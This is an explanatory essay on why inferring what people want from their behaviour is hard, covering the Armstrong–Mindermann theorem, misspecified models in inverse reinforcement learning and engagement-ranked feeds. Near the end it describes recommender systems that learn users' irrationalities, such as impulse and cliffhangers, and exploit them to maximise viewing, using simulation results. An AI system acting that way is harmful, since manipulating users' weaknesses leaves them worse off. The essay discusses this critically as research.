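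Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem", in which a system has to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants. He calls it easy only because the system is given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, neither of which any real system has. Christiano still considers the problem wide open, and very hard even when the person is making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

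People make mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. A system that copies Tom exactly will copy his mistakes too. To help him do better than he would alone, it has to know which of his actions not to copy. More accurate prediction won't reveal this, because a model that counts the crisps as a mistake and one that counts them as a treat make the same prediction. Working out what the human brain is optimising wouldn't solve the problem either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what Tom wants his assistant to pursue.

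Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, works in some narrow domains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how a team working on Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Christiano explains such successes by saying that people in narrow domains are roughly rational and that a simple model of their mistakes is roughly right. He doubts that the method would work for designing a city or running a company. Harari moves from driving directions to marriage, which is not the kind of domain where the method has succeeded.

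### Every want fits the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone places no limit on what a person might want. Their proof uses three terms:

- A policy, π, is a complete list of what the person does in every situation.
- A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it.
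- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits.

An account of Tom consists of a planner and a reward function. It fits him if the planner turns that reward function into his actual policy, or p(R) = π. The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

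1. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function goes into it.
2. Then p(R) = π.

An observer who knows everything a person would ever do can't rule out any reward function, even one under which the person wants only to collect stamps.

The table shows four accounts of Tom's evenings. The first three are versions of trivial accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct for any policy. Most people who know Tom would give the fourth.

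| Account of Tom | Reward for eating crisps | Reward for not eating | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect chooser who wants crisps | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| A perfectly perverse chooser who hates crisps | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Someone who wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Eats by rote, whatever the rewards |
| A weak-willed person who wants to be healthy | −0.3 | 0 | Gives later harm too little weight |

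In the weak-willed account, Tom gains 0.2 from the taste and loses 0.5 from the harm to his health, so he would be better off without the crisps. But at nine o'clock he counts only 30% of the harm, or 0.15. The crisps then seem worth 0.05, and he eats them.

Four accounts of Tom predict exactly the same behaviour that evening, but they differ on whether the assistant should order more crisps. It should if he is a perfect chooser, and it should not if he is perverse or weak-willed. If he wants nothing, it makes no difference.

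The trivial accounts also fit Tom's other behaviour, because they can be built from his complete policy. On Sunday, for instance, he asks his sister to stop bringing crisps when she visits. This seems to favour the weak-willed account, but Tom would do the same if he were a perfect chooser who wants to make that request on Sunday and eat crisps on Monday, or if he wanted nothing and did both by rote.

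A person's behaviour does not fully determine their reward function, which describes how much they value different outcomes. Doubling every reward would not change what the person does, but this ambiguity is harmless because the order of their preferences stays the same. An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments. If the person may be irrational, more environments don't necessarily help, because different reward functions can each explain the same behaviour when paired with a suitable model of how the person chooses actions.

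### Why the simplest explanation need not be the sensible one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle does not clearly rule out the perverse chooser. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the trivial accounts are very simple by this measure.

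A program can run any account that fits Tom, however sensible, to obtain his policy. Adding a short instruction such as "he wants to do whatever this policy does" then produces the perfect chooser. Similar instructions produce the other two trivial accounts, so each of the three is at most slightly longer than the shortest account of any kind.

Reversing the sensible account also takes little extra code. The program puts a minus sign in front of every reward and has the planner reverse the signs again before choosing, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. Tom now wants to be ill, dislikes the taste of crisps, and acts on the opposite of his wants. The two accounts are almost equally simple, so simplicity is little help in telling whether a man wants to be healthy or ill, although an assistant should treat the two cases in opposite ways.

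Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably longer than the trivial ones. A sensible account has to specify how far each bias distorts each decision. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A table of behaviour lists what people paid, but a sensible account also has to state how much of each price was a mistake, which takes extra information.

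The conjecture could be false. Perhaps Tom's brain really produces his behaviour from something like wants and weaknesses, and describing these is the shortest way to describe what he does. The trivial accounts would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the sensible one. A physicist could construct trivial theories in the same way, for example by moving everything that ever happens into the starting conditions of the universe, and few people think this makes simplicity useless in physics.

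Even if the sensible account were slightly shorter, that would be weak evidence for it. Which of two programs is shorter by a few characters depends on the programming language, and the reversed account would be almost as short in any reasonable one. An assistant that acts on Tom's reward function needs the right account, although either would do for predicting him. Armstrong and Mindermann found that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

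### The cost of guessing wrong

Computer scientists use regret to measure how much worse an agent does by acting on the wrong reward function. Regret is the best score the agent could have achieved minus the score it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

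Suppose the assistant decides on each of ten nights whether to supply crisps. Tom either gains 1 point on each night with crisps and loses 1 on each night without them, or the reverse. If the assistant always supplies them, its regret is 0 if he wants crisps and 20 if he hates them. If it never supplies them, the two figures swap. Supplying them on five nights gives a regret of 10 in either case, and no plan has a better worst case. The general result holds for the same reason. An assistant's regrets under a reward function and its exact opposite always add up to the gap between the best and worst policies.

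This claim is about the worst case and assumes that the assistant can't rule out any reward function. If the assistant could assign a probability of only 1% to Tom hating crisps, its expected regret from always supplying them would be 0.2 points. So the bound is no reason to expect disaster from every shopping assistant. But the assistant would have to get the 1% from something other than Tom's behaviour, because he would behave the same way if he hated crisps and chose perversely.

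### How people manage

Tom's sister can easily tell that he wants to eat fewer crisps, and his friends would probably agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can often tell what others want. They conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned purely from watching behaviour, about what others tend to want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions.

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought all interpretation depends on something similar. Someone who meets a speaker of an unknown language needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the words mean, but can't easily learn those beliefs without understanding the words. Davidson's principle of charity lets the interpreter start by assuming the speaker is mostly right and reasonable, by the interpreter's own standards.

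Charity rules out the perverse chooser and the man who wants nothing, but it doesn't clearly favour seeing Tom as weak-willed over seeing him as a perfect chooser, who would be the more rational of the two. To see him as weak-willed, his sister has to accept that he is unreasonable at nine o'clock so that the rest of his life, including his request to her, makes better sense. She has already decided that the request represents what he wants and the eating doesn't. That is plausible, but it treats his more reflective self as the standard, and that choice needs its own defence.

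People also don't share all the assumptions they use to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If Tom's sister and his doctor disagreed about whether an evening treat was a weakness, watching him for longer would not show who was right.

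### Speech and brain data

Tom could also tell the assistant that he wants to eat fewer crisps. But speech is behaviour too, so the theorem still applies, and the trivial accounts explain what he says as easily as what he eats. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares this to listening to a dishonest politician, whose speeches are poor evidence of the politician's views. To learn from what Tom says, a system has to assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. This is usually reasonable, but he was wrong for years about how much he drank.

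Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Tom wants the same thing in both cases, any difference must come from bias. People seem to discount the future less when approving than when acting. The comparison could reduce the number of assumptions a system needs, but it would still need some. A difference shows that Tom's eating or his approval is biased, but not which, since he may approve of salad because it sounds better.

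Brain data could help more, because the theorem covers only what a person does, not how they come to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker in which Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. These opposite wants lead to the same call. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning in her brain might see whether she was judging her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

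That works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure stands for. Neurons have no labels, unlike the variables in a computer program, one of which may be called "chance of winning". As with scans for pain, researchers have to interpret the scan using what people say or do, which requires assumptions about speech and behaviour. Once they have made these assumptions for many people, a scan might still reveal something Tom hasn't said, perhaps that he barely enjoys the crisps, which would count against the perfect chooser.

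### Whether language models have learned the assumptions

Language models offer another way to get the missing assumptions, because people have written so much about wants, temptation and regret. In an optimistic scenario that Armstrong considered in 2020, developers label a few examples of biases and preferences. These examples teach the system roughly what a preference is, and it can then use psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels as information about what people want. Without the labelled examples, it might treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour.

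In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a few examples aren't enough to teach a system to tell preferences from biases, because the two are too closely entangled. Someone who pays more for chocolate after thinking of a high number is showing anchoring bias, while someone who pays more for it in an attractive box may simply like the box. Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias has nearly the same form as a taste. A system could sort all its training examples correctly and still get the first unfamiliar case wrong, and greater intelligence wouldn't help if the examples didn't establish where the line between bias and preference falls.

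The optimistic scenario now looks right for ordinary cases. A current chatbot told about Tom's crisps and his request to his sister would almost certainly infer that he was struggling with temptation. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the model's assumptions come from human writing and from developers who train it to interpret that writing as people do. A system given only Tom's behaviour and a preference for short programs would lack both sources of assumptions.

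Applying the assumptions to a particular person is harder. The digital twins Peng and colleagues tested were too rational, even with hundreds of each person's answers in their prompts. A model can apparently describe human weakness in general and still misjudge how much of it one person has. It can also learn only the assumptions people have written down, so more text won't settle who is right when people disagree, as they do about the person who counts blades of grass.

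### What extra assumptions buy

Economists have long inferred wants from choices by adding assumptions, and an example from Rawat and Rust shows why they need them. If a person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, their behaviour supplies ten numbers, the probability of one of the actions in each situation. But it takes 211 numbers to fully describe the person's rewards, patience and beliefs about what each action leads to.

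Beliefs and wants are especially easy to confuse. Suppose Tom switches to vegetable crisps because he wrongly thinks they are good for him. If an observer assumes that his beliefs are accurate, an assumption economists call rational expectations, they will conclude that he doesn't mind the fat and salt. If they assume instead that he wants to be healthy, they will conclude that he is wrong about the crisps. The observer has to assume something about Tom's beliefs to infer his wants, or about his wants to infer his beliefs.

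Researchers can fairly safely assume what professional tennis players want, but few everyday choices have such an obvious aim. Anderson and colleagues (2025), whose study Rawat and Rust describe, assumed that servers want to win the game. With some further assumptions, they could then use where players aimed their serves to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances. They concluded that some poor play came from distorted beliefs.

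Baker and colleagues, in psychology, infer a person's beliefs and wants together. They assume that the person plans sensibly but may have false beliefs, and look for the combination of beliefs and wants that best explains what the person does. If Tom reads the label on the vegetable crisps, frowns and puts them back, he probably wants to be healthy and had thought the crisps were healthy. The sequence is more informative than a single purchase because his belief changes partway through while his wants presumably stay the same. The method still has to assume that Tom plans sensibly, and he may not do so at nine o'clock.

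Researchers also commonly fix the value of one option in advance. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction and set the value of giving up on a story at zero, which let them estimate how much readers valued continuing. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. For Ruth, closing the video app is worth more at midnight than at noon, because she needs to sleep. If a model set that value at zero at both times, any late-night reluctance to keep watching would be misread as a lower opinion of the videos. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, similarly notes that when a model omits part of someone's situation, the inferred rewards can include the effects of their beliefs and constraints. For example, a commuter who drives because there is no bus may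 appear to love driving.

Real systems also lack Christiano's complete table, so they have to predict what people will do in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this can be impossible even when the agent chooses perfectly and the observer knows its goal. Its example is a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its usual patients. The AI could hold either of two beliefs about how the disease works. Both fit everything an observer has seen, but they lead to opposite choices for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure.

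A person may still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before deciding that they like thrillers best. If an observer assumes only that this viewer will eventually do about as well as if they had always chosen their best genre, the observer can learn which genre that is but not how much the viewer likes the others. A viewer who watches only thrillers might hate comedies or like them just as much, and seeing them choose more thrillers wouldn't show which is true.

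The observer can learn far more by making two assumptions. The first is that the viewer chooses each genre with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably they pick what they like. The second is that the viewer's estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. Suppose β is 1 and the viewer settles into choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. Thrillers are then worth ln(60/30), or 0.69, more to them than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(30/10), or 1.10, more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero under these assumptions as the choices accumulate, provided the viewer keeps choosing every genre occasionally.

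The formula can measure how strongly the viewer prefers thrillers because they occasionally choose a documentary. If they only watched thrillers, their choices would reveal only a favourite. But the formula assumes that people most want whatever they choose most often, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture the limits of human rationality. If Tom skipped his crisps one night in thirty, the formula would score eating them 3.37 higher than going without, a gap nearly five times the one between thrillers and comedies for the viewer. Another year of the same behaviour would only increase the system's confidence in that estimate.

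## How a wrong model of behaviour produces systematic error

The formula that makes Tom's habit look like a strong preference is called Boltzmann rationality, and it is the most common model of human choice in inverse reinforcement learning. It makes the probability of each choice proportional to exp(β × value), so people choose at random if β is 0 and come closer to always choosing the best option as β grows. The formula allows for mistakes, but it never makes a worse option more likely than a better one. Temptation can, and when it does, a model that leaves out temptation is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions contain an error that more data of the same kind does not correct.

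### Growing surer of the wrong answer

Suppose that every night Ruth's phone offers her a kitchen video and the next chapter of her novel. The chapter is worth 1 unit more to her, and β is 1. If she chose by value alone, she would tap the video 27% of the time. But late at night, impulse adds 2 units to the video's pull without adding to its value. The video's pull is then 1 unit stronger than the chapter's, so she taps it with probability e / (1 + e), or 73%.

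A system that ignores impulse works backwards from the 73%. It calculates ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1 and infers that the video is worth 1 unit more than the chapter, which is the reverse of the truth.

More data makes this worse. The standard error of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary between samples, is 1 / √(*n* × 0.73 × 0.27) after *n* choices. After 100 choices it is about 0.23, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 1.44. After 10,000 choices it is 0.023, and the interval runs from 0.96 to 1.04, although the true figure is −1. The system's forecasts would not reveal the problem, since it predicts that Ruth will tap the video 73% of the time and she does.

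Some errors in the model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a wrong β doesn't change the order of the inferred preferences. If the system assumed β was 2, it would put the gap between the video and the chapter at 0.5 instead of 1, but would still rank them the same way. With a wrong β, the system misjudges how erratic Ruth is. Impulse is different because it pushes her in one direction, so its effect doesn't average out.

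A small impulse would also cause only a small error. If it added only 0.5 units, the system would infer that the chapter was better by 0.5, which is too low, but it would still rank the options correctly. The estimated difference is always off by the size of the omitted impulse, so the ranking reverses once the impulse exceeds the real difference in value.

The estimate also depends on when Ruth uses her phone. If she made half her choices at noon, when impulse added nothing, she would tap the video 50% of the time overall, and the system would infer that she had no preference. A system that analysed noon and midnight separately would detect the difference, but it would still have to infer which set of choices showed what she wanted.

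### How large the errors can get

In Ruth's case, the error in the inferred values is no larger than the error in the model. However, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred values, so companies cannot rely on improving their models step by step.

Skalse and Abate compare reward functions by how they rank all possible ways of behaving. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that if a system is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the person's actual one. This holds for Boltzmann rationality and the other standard models of behaviour.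 They prove the same for errors about what each action leads to.

A small error can matter a great deal. Suppose Ruth gives tomorrow 90% of the weight she gives today, and a late night brings her 90 units of fun now and 100 units of tiredness tomorrow. She values the late night at 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so she behaves exactly as she would if late nights brought neither fun nor tiredness, and nobody could tell from her choices which account is true. But a system that gave tomorrow a weight of 80% would value the late night at 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10 if it brought both, and at 0 if it brought neither. If the fun and tiredness were a hundred times larger, the difference would be 1,000. However close the two weights are, some amounts of fun and tiredness would make the difference outweigh everything else Ruth cares about.

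Small errors about behaviour also cause problems. Someone who very slightly prefers the chapter behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers the video, although they want opposite things. Skalse and Abate accept that this isn't worrying on its own, because such weak preferences are unlikely, but they prove that the problem remains even if the system considers only reward functions above a minimum size. A reward function can be large because it contains amounts that cancel out, like the fun and the tiredness.

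Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a similar worst case for choices along a continuous range, such as the settings of a heating dial. Suppose a system sees someone choose a hot setting and infers that they like warmth. The person might really like the cold but have an odd attraction to that exact setting. If the attraction covers a narrow enough range of settings, the system's model of the person is almost perfect, but its conclusion is badly wrong. Hong and colleagues show that such a person is possible for any model and any record of choices. They think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the oddity would have to fall exactly on the choices the system observed.

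Their main result is more hopeful. Under certain conditions,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / *c*) × average error in the model of behaviour.

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving this error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

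The theorem requires that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best, and that a property called strong log-concavity holds. This means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against the strength of a want, the curve is a dome that never flattens out or rises a second time, and *c* measures how sharply it bends where it bends least. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a want grows can't become more attractive again as the want grows further. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and would not switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better.

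People who manage their own temptations can break this rule, even though it sounds reasonable. Someone who is indifferent to crisps leaves the shop without any, someone who quite likes them buys a bag, and someone who craves them, as Tom does, may refuse to have them in the house. So the probability of leaving without crisps falls as the liking grows, then rises again. The requirement of a single best-fitting reward function is even harder to meet, because a person's behaviour usually fits many. Skalse and Abate raise this objection, and they also object to measuring error by the difference between reward numbers, because 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but lead to opposite actions.

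Hong and colleagues tested their result on a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The system had to use an imitation of their play to infer the pad's location, and its answer improved steadily as its model of the players improved. This is good evidence that the result holds for tasks where the goal is a single unknown number and everyone is trying to reach it. But a profile of what Ruth wants from her evenings has many more unknowns, and nobody has given her a goal.

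Neither set of theorems shows how large errors usually are. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so one bizarre counterexample defeats it. A system with sensible expectations about people could ignore many such counterexamples. The theorem of Hong and colleagues guarantees small errors only when the model is nearly right. Ruth's taps meet its conditions if her preferences lie within a limited range, but the system still gets her preference backwards because its model omits an impulse of 2 units, which is a large omission.

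### Other wrong assumptions

Impulse is only one of the things a model can leave out or get wrong. It can also be wrong about any of these:

- The options a person saw. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A system that assumes they saw both infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more.
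- What the person believed. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that assumes the student's forecast was accurate infers that they meant to finish late.
- The person's time horizon. If the system assumes that the same student cares mainly about the short term, it may infer that they enjoy long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues would not want it to delete the paper so that the student could have the "joy" of writing it again. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a system may also have only short-term data about each person, in which case it could see the long nights but not what they were for.
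- The features the model can represent. Ruth watches some kitchen videos because her sister sent them and will want to talk about them. If the model describes videos only by subject and length, it will put this down to an interest in kitchens.

Freedman and colleagues studied mistakes about options in more detail. They simulated a person choosing a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot that used the route to infer what the person wanted. The robot assumed Boltzmann rationality but had the wrong list of the routes open to the person. The researchers compared its results with those it would have got with the right list.

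The mistake usually made no difference to what the robot did, and sometimes it helped. If the person would have chosen the same route from either list, and each list is equally likely to be the real one, the gains and losses average out to zero.

The worst results came when the robot's list included a better route that the person didn't have and left out some routes that the person did have. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list wrongly included a better route but left nothing out. Suppose a corner shop has only two sandwiches left, a stale egg one and an even staler tuna one, and Ruth takes the egg. If a system's list of her options consists of the egg sandwich, fresh soup and a salad, she seems to have picked the worst item, and the system infers that she likes stale food. If the list also included the tuna, the system would at least have evidence that she turned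 down something staler.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that systems should assume a person had too many options rather than too few. They drew most of their lists of options at random, so their results don't show how often such mistakes happen with real people. A recommender system has the advantage of an exact record of what it put on the screen, but it has no record of which items Ruth noticed or whether her novel was in another room.

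### Learning a person's biases

The obvious fix is to include the biases in the model. If the system knew that impulse added 2 units to the video's pull, it could subtract 2 from its estimate of 1 and get the right answer, −1. Even if it put the impulse at 1.5, it would get −0.5 and still infer that Ruth preferred the chapter.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this in *Human irrationality* on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. Treating a biased person's errors as random, as the Boltzmann rationality model does, could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and relying on the system's prior beliefs. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

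A bias that the system models correctly can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour would. In one example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like going fast. A short-sighted driver who likes speed pulls out to overtake, even though it won't help, so an observer who knows about the short-sightedness can tell that the driver likes speed.

A person's biases are hard to identify. Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn them from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids in search of rewards, including some who gave in to nearby temptations and some who were overconfident. The table shows how much of the available reward a system could obtain by acting on what it inferred these people wanted, averaged over all 12 kinds.

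| How the system modelled people's choices | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed they choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks where it knew what they wanted | 89.5% |
| Learned with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect the result in the last row, since the system had no way to separate people's wants from their biases. When the system had some help, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong model, but the neural network was itself inaccurate. When the simulated people chose perfectly, an exact model of them obtained 98.1% of the reward and the best-informed network obtained 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

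Later work has largely solved that technical problem. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer what people want directly from their behaviour, without a model of how they choose. The network came close to the maximum score on the same test. In a simulated robotics task, it inferred where an object should go from gestures that only pointed towards the place, and a robot trained on its answers did almost as well as one trained on the true goal.

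But the network learned from 1,280 tasks in which the researchers already knew the goal, each with 100 examples of behaviour. Nobody has such data about Ruth's evenings. To collect it, researchers would need to know what she really wanted on many occasions, and her own answers might contain the biases they were trying to measure. Chan and colleagues give this problem as a reason for using simulated people. Researchers could instead give volunteers goals, such as finding a recipe quickly, and study their mistakes. This might reveal how people misread a screen, but a volunteer looking for a recipe the researchers chose may not feel the temptation that Ruth feels at midnight.

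These methods also work only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in later use as they did in the training data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier work on modelling people's biases treats behaviour as fixed over time. If Ruth learned to resist the videos, a system that went on subtracting 2 units would underestimate how much she liked them.

A more cautious approach is to assume only a limit on how badly someone chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a method that keeps every reward function on which a person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a given amount. Ruth loses 1 unit on 73% of nights, an average of 0.73 a night. If the system allowed for a loss of up to 0.75, it would conclude that the chapter might be better by as much as 1.03 units or the video by as much as 2.8. That range includes the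 true value but is too wide to settle what to show her. If the system allowed for a loss of only 0.5, it would exclude the true value, so the method still needs a sound assumption about how well she chooses.

### What else a system can do with biases

A system that knows how strongly impulse affects Ruth's choices can correct for that effect to work out what she wants, but it can also use her impulsiveness to get her to watch more videos. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values. A system that knows only Ruth's values has to offer her something she values to achieve its goal, whereas one that knows only her weaknesses can achieve its goal without giving her anything.

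A simulated recommender illustrates this. It picks one video a day from 1,000 for each of 150 users. Five features of each video appeal to the user's preferences, and five, such as cliffhangers, appeal to their irrationalities. The simulation scores a video's benefit to the user as its fit with their preferences minus the value of what else they could have done with the time.

When the system had full information about the users and was set to maximise the number of videos they finished, they finished about 77% and were worse off by 2.4 points per video. When it chose the videos that best fitted their preferences, they finished only 46% but were better off by about 3 points. A system that started with information only about preferences did less harm at first. As it learned which videos people finished, it also learned their weaknesses, and its results moved towards those of the system with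 full information.

Gorman and Armstrong's simulation assumes that cliffhangers have no value for the viewer. The harm follows from that assumption, so the figures are weak evidence about real video apps. But the comparison does show that the same knowledge can leave users better or worse off depending on the system's objective. It also suggests that withholding information about biases from a system would not protect users for long if exploiting those biases still served its objective.

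Gorman and Armstrong recommend that systems learn values directly instead of learning biases and then working out values from behaviour. For Ruth, that would mean using evidence other than her taps, such as asking her in the afternoon what she would like to see at eleven. Her answer could also be wrong, but late-night impulse would probably affect it less.

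## What recommender systems learn from engagement, and what they miss

Like most feeds, Ruth's video app relies mainly on her engagement, meaning her measured use of the service, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. It could instead ask her in the afternoon what she would like to see at eleven. Ranking by engagement assumes that people want more of whatever they click on and watch. Researchers have compared engagement-based rankings with what users say they want, and companies have tried asking users questions, giving them controls and showing them their own profiles.

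### How a feed ranks its items

Each time Ruth opens a feed, the recommender system scores the items it could show her and puts the highest scores first. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. The core of a typical score is a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do:

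score = *a* × P(like) + *b* × P(reply) + *c* × P(watch to the end) + …

P(like) is the estimated probability that Ruth will like the item. The company sets the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, which can matter as much as the predictions. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in code Twitter, now X, published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

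Suppose a social network ranks posts by giving likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 27. Ruth has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.47. She has a 2% chance of liking an insulting post about teachers and a 3% chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.83. The network puts the insulting post above the photo, although she is ten times as likely to like the photo.

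X released newer ranking code in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Such releases can show what a company rewards, but they reveal little about any one user. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that X's 2023 release left out the trained models that make the predictions and the data behind them.

Real scores often have hundreds more terms. Engagement dominates most large feeds, but many platforms also add a quality score that is the same for every viewer, such as a penalty for clickbait.

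### How a well-meaning platform can go wrong

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a platform could make its users worse off even if it wanted only to make them happy, because it observes how long they stay but not how much they gain. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that the guests have emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when some of them were hoping the host would take it away. Bad feeds are commonly blamed on advertising, which gives companies a reason to keep people too long, but the paper's argument does not depend on that incentive.

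One model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and measures the user's gain by what the reflective side values. Suppose each video is worth 2 units to Ruth while she still wants to watch, and every video takes up time worth 1 unit to her. After each video there is an 80% chance that she wants more, so she gets value from an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 videos. Her average gain from these is 5 × (2 − 1) = 5 units. Any further videos she watches are worth nothing to her, and each reduces her gain by 1 unit.

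Her reflective side would stop at that point. But each video has a probability *p* of appealing to her impulsive side, and when it does, she goes on to the next one. On average she watches *p* / (1 − *p*) more videos than she wanted.

| Probability that impulse carries her on | Videos watched | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

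The last row shows what would happen if Ruth opened the app. In the model she doesn't, because her reflective side decides whether to open it and foresees the loss. As the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, her sessions grow from 5 videos to 10, and then she abruptly quits. A platform that maximised viewing would keep her sessions at 10 videos, where she gains nothing.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the app found better videos, so that Ruth wanted 8 on average and watched none on impulse, she would watch 8 and gain 8. If it raised *p* to 0.75 instead, she would also watch 8 but gain only 2. The platform can't tell from the length of her sessions which change it has made.

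Videos that appeal to impulse aren't always bad for Ruth either. Suppose more compelling videos are also somewhat better, so that each one has a value of 2 + 0.8*p*. Her gain then rises from 5 when *p* is 0 to 6 when *p* is 0.5, and falls to zero only when *p* reaches about 0.9. Whether a platform should make its videos more compelling therefore depends on what else changes, such as their value to the viewer.

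Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an independent browser add-on, designed only to reorder the feed for the user's benefit, would make the same mistake if it had only her behaviour to go on. A personal agent would too, because better motives would not supply the missing information.

### Whether people want what they engage with

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated how much of real engagement comes from impulse, using an experiment with about 2,000 Android users in the United States. They gave some participants a tool for limiting their future screen time. Nobody had to set a limit, but people with the tool spent about 16% less time on social media and similar apps over 12 weeks. Someone already using their phone exactly as much as they wanted would have had no reason to limit it.

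From this and other results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model, but it implies that most use is not caused by self-control problems. They also found that people were partly unaware of these problems. So while the user in Kleinberg's model foresees a loss of 4 units and stays away, a real user might open the app and take the loss.

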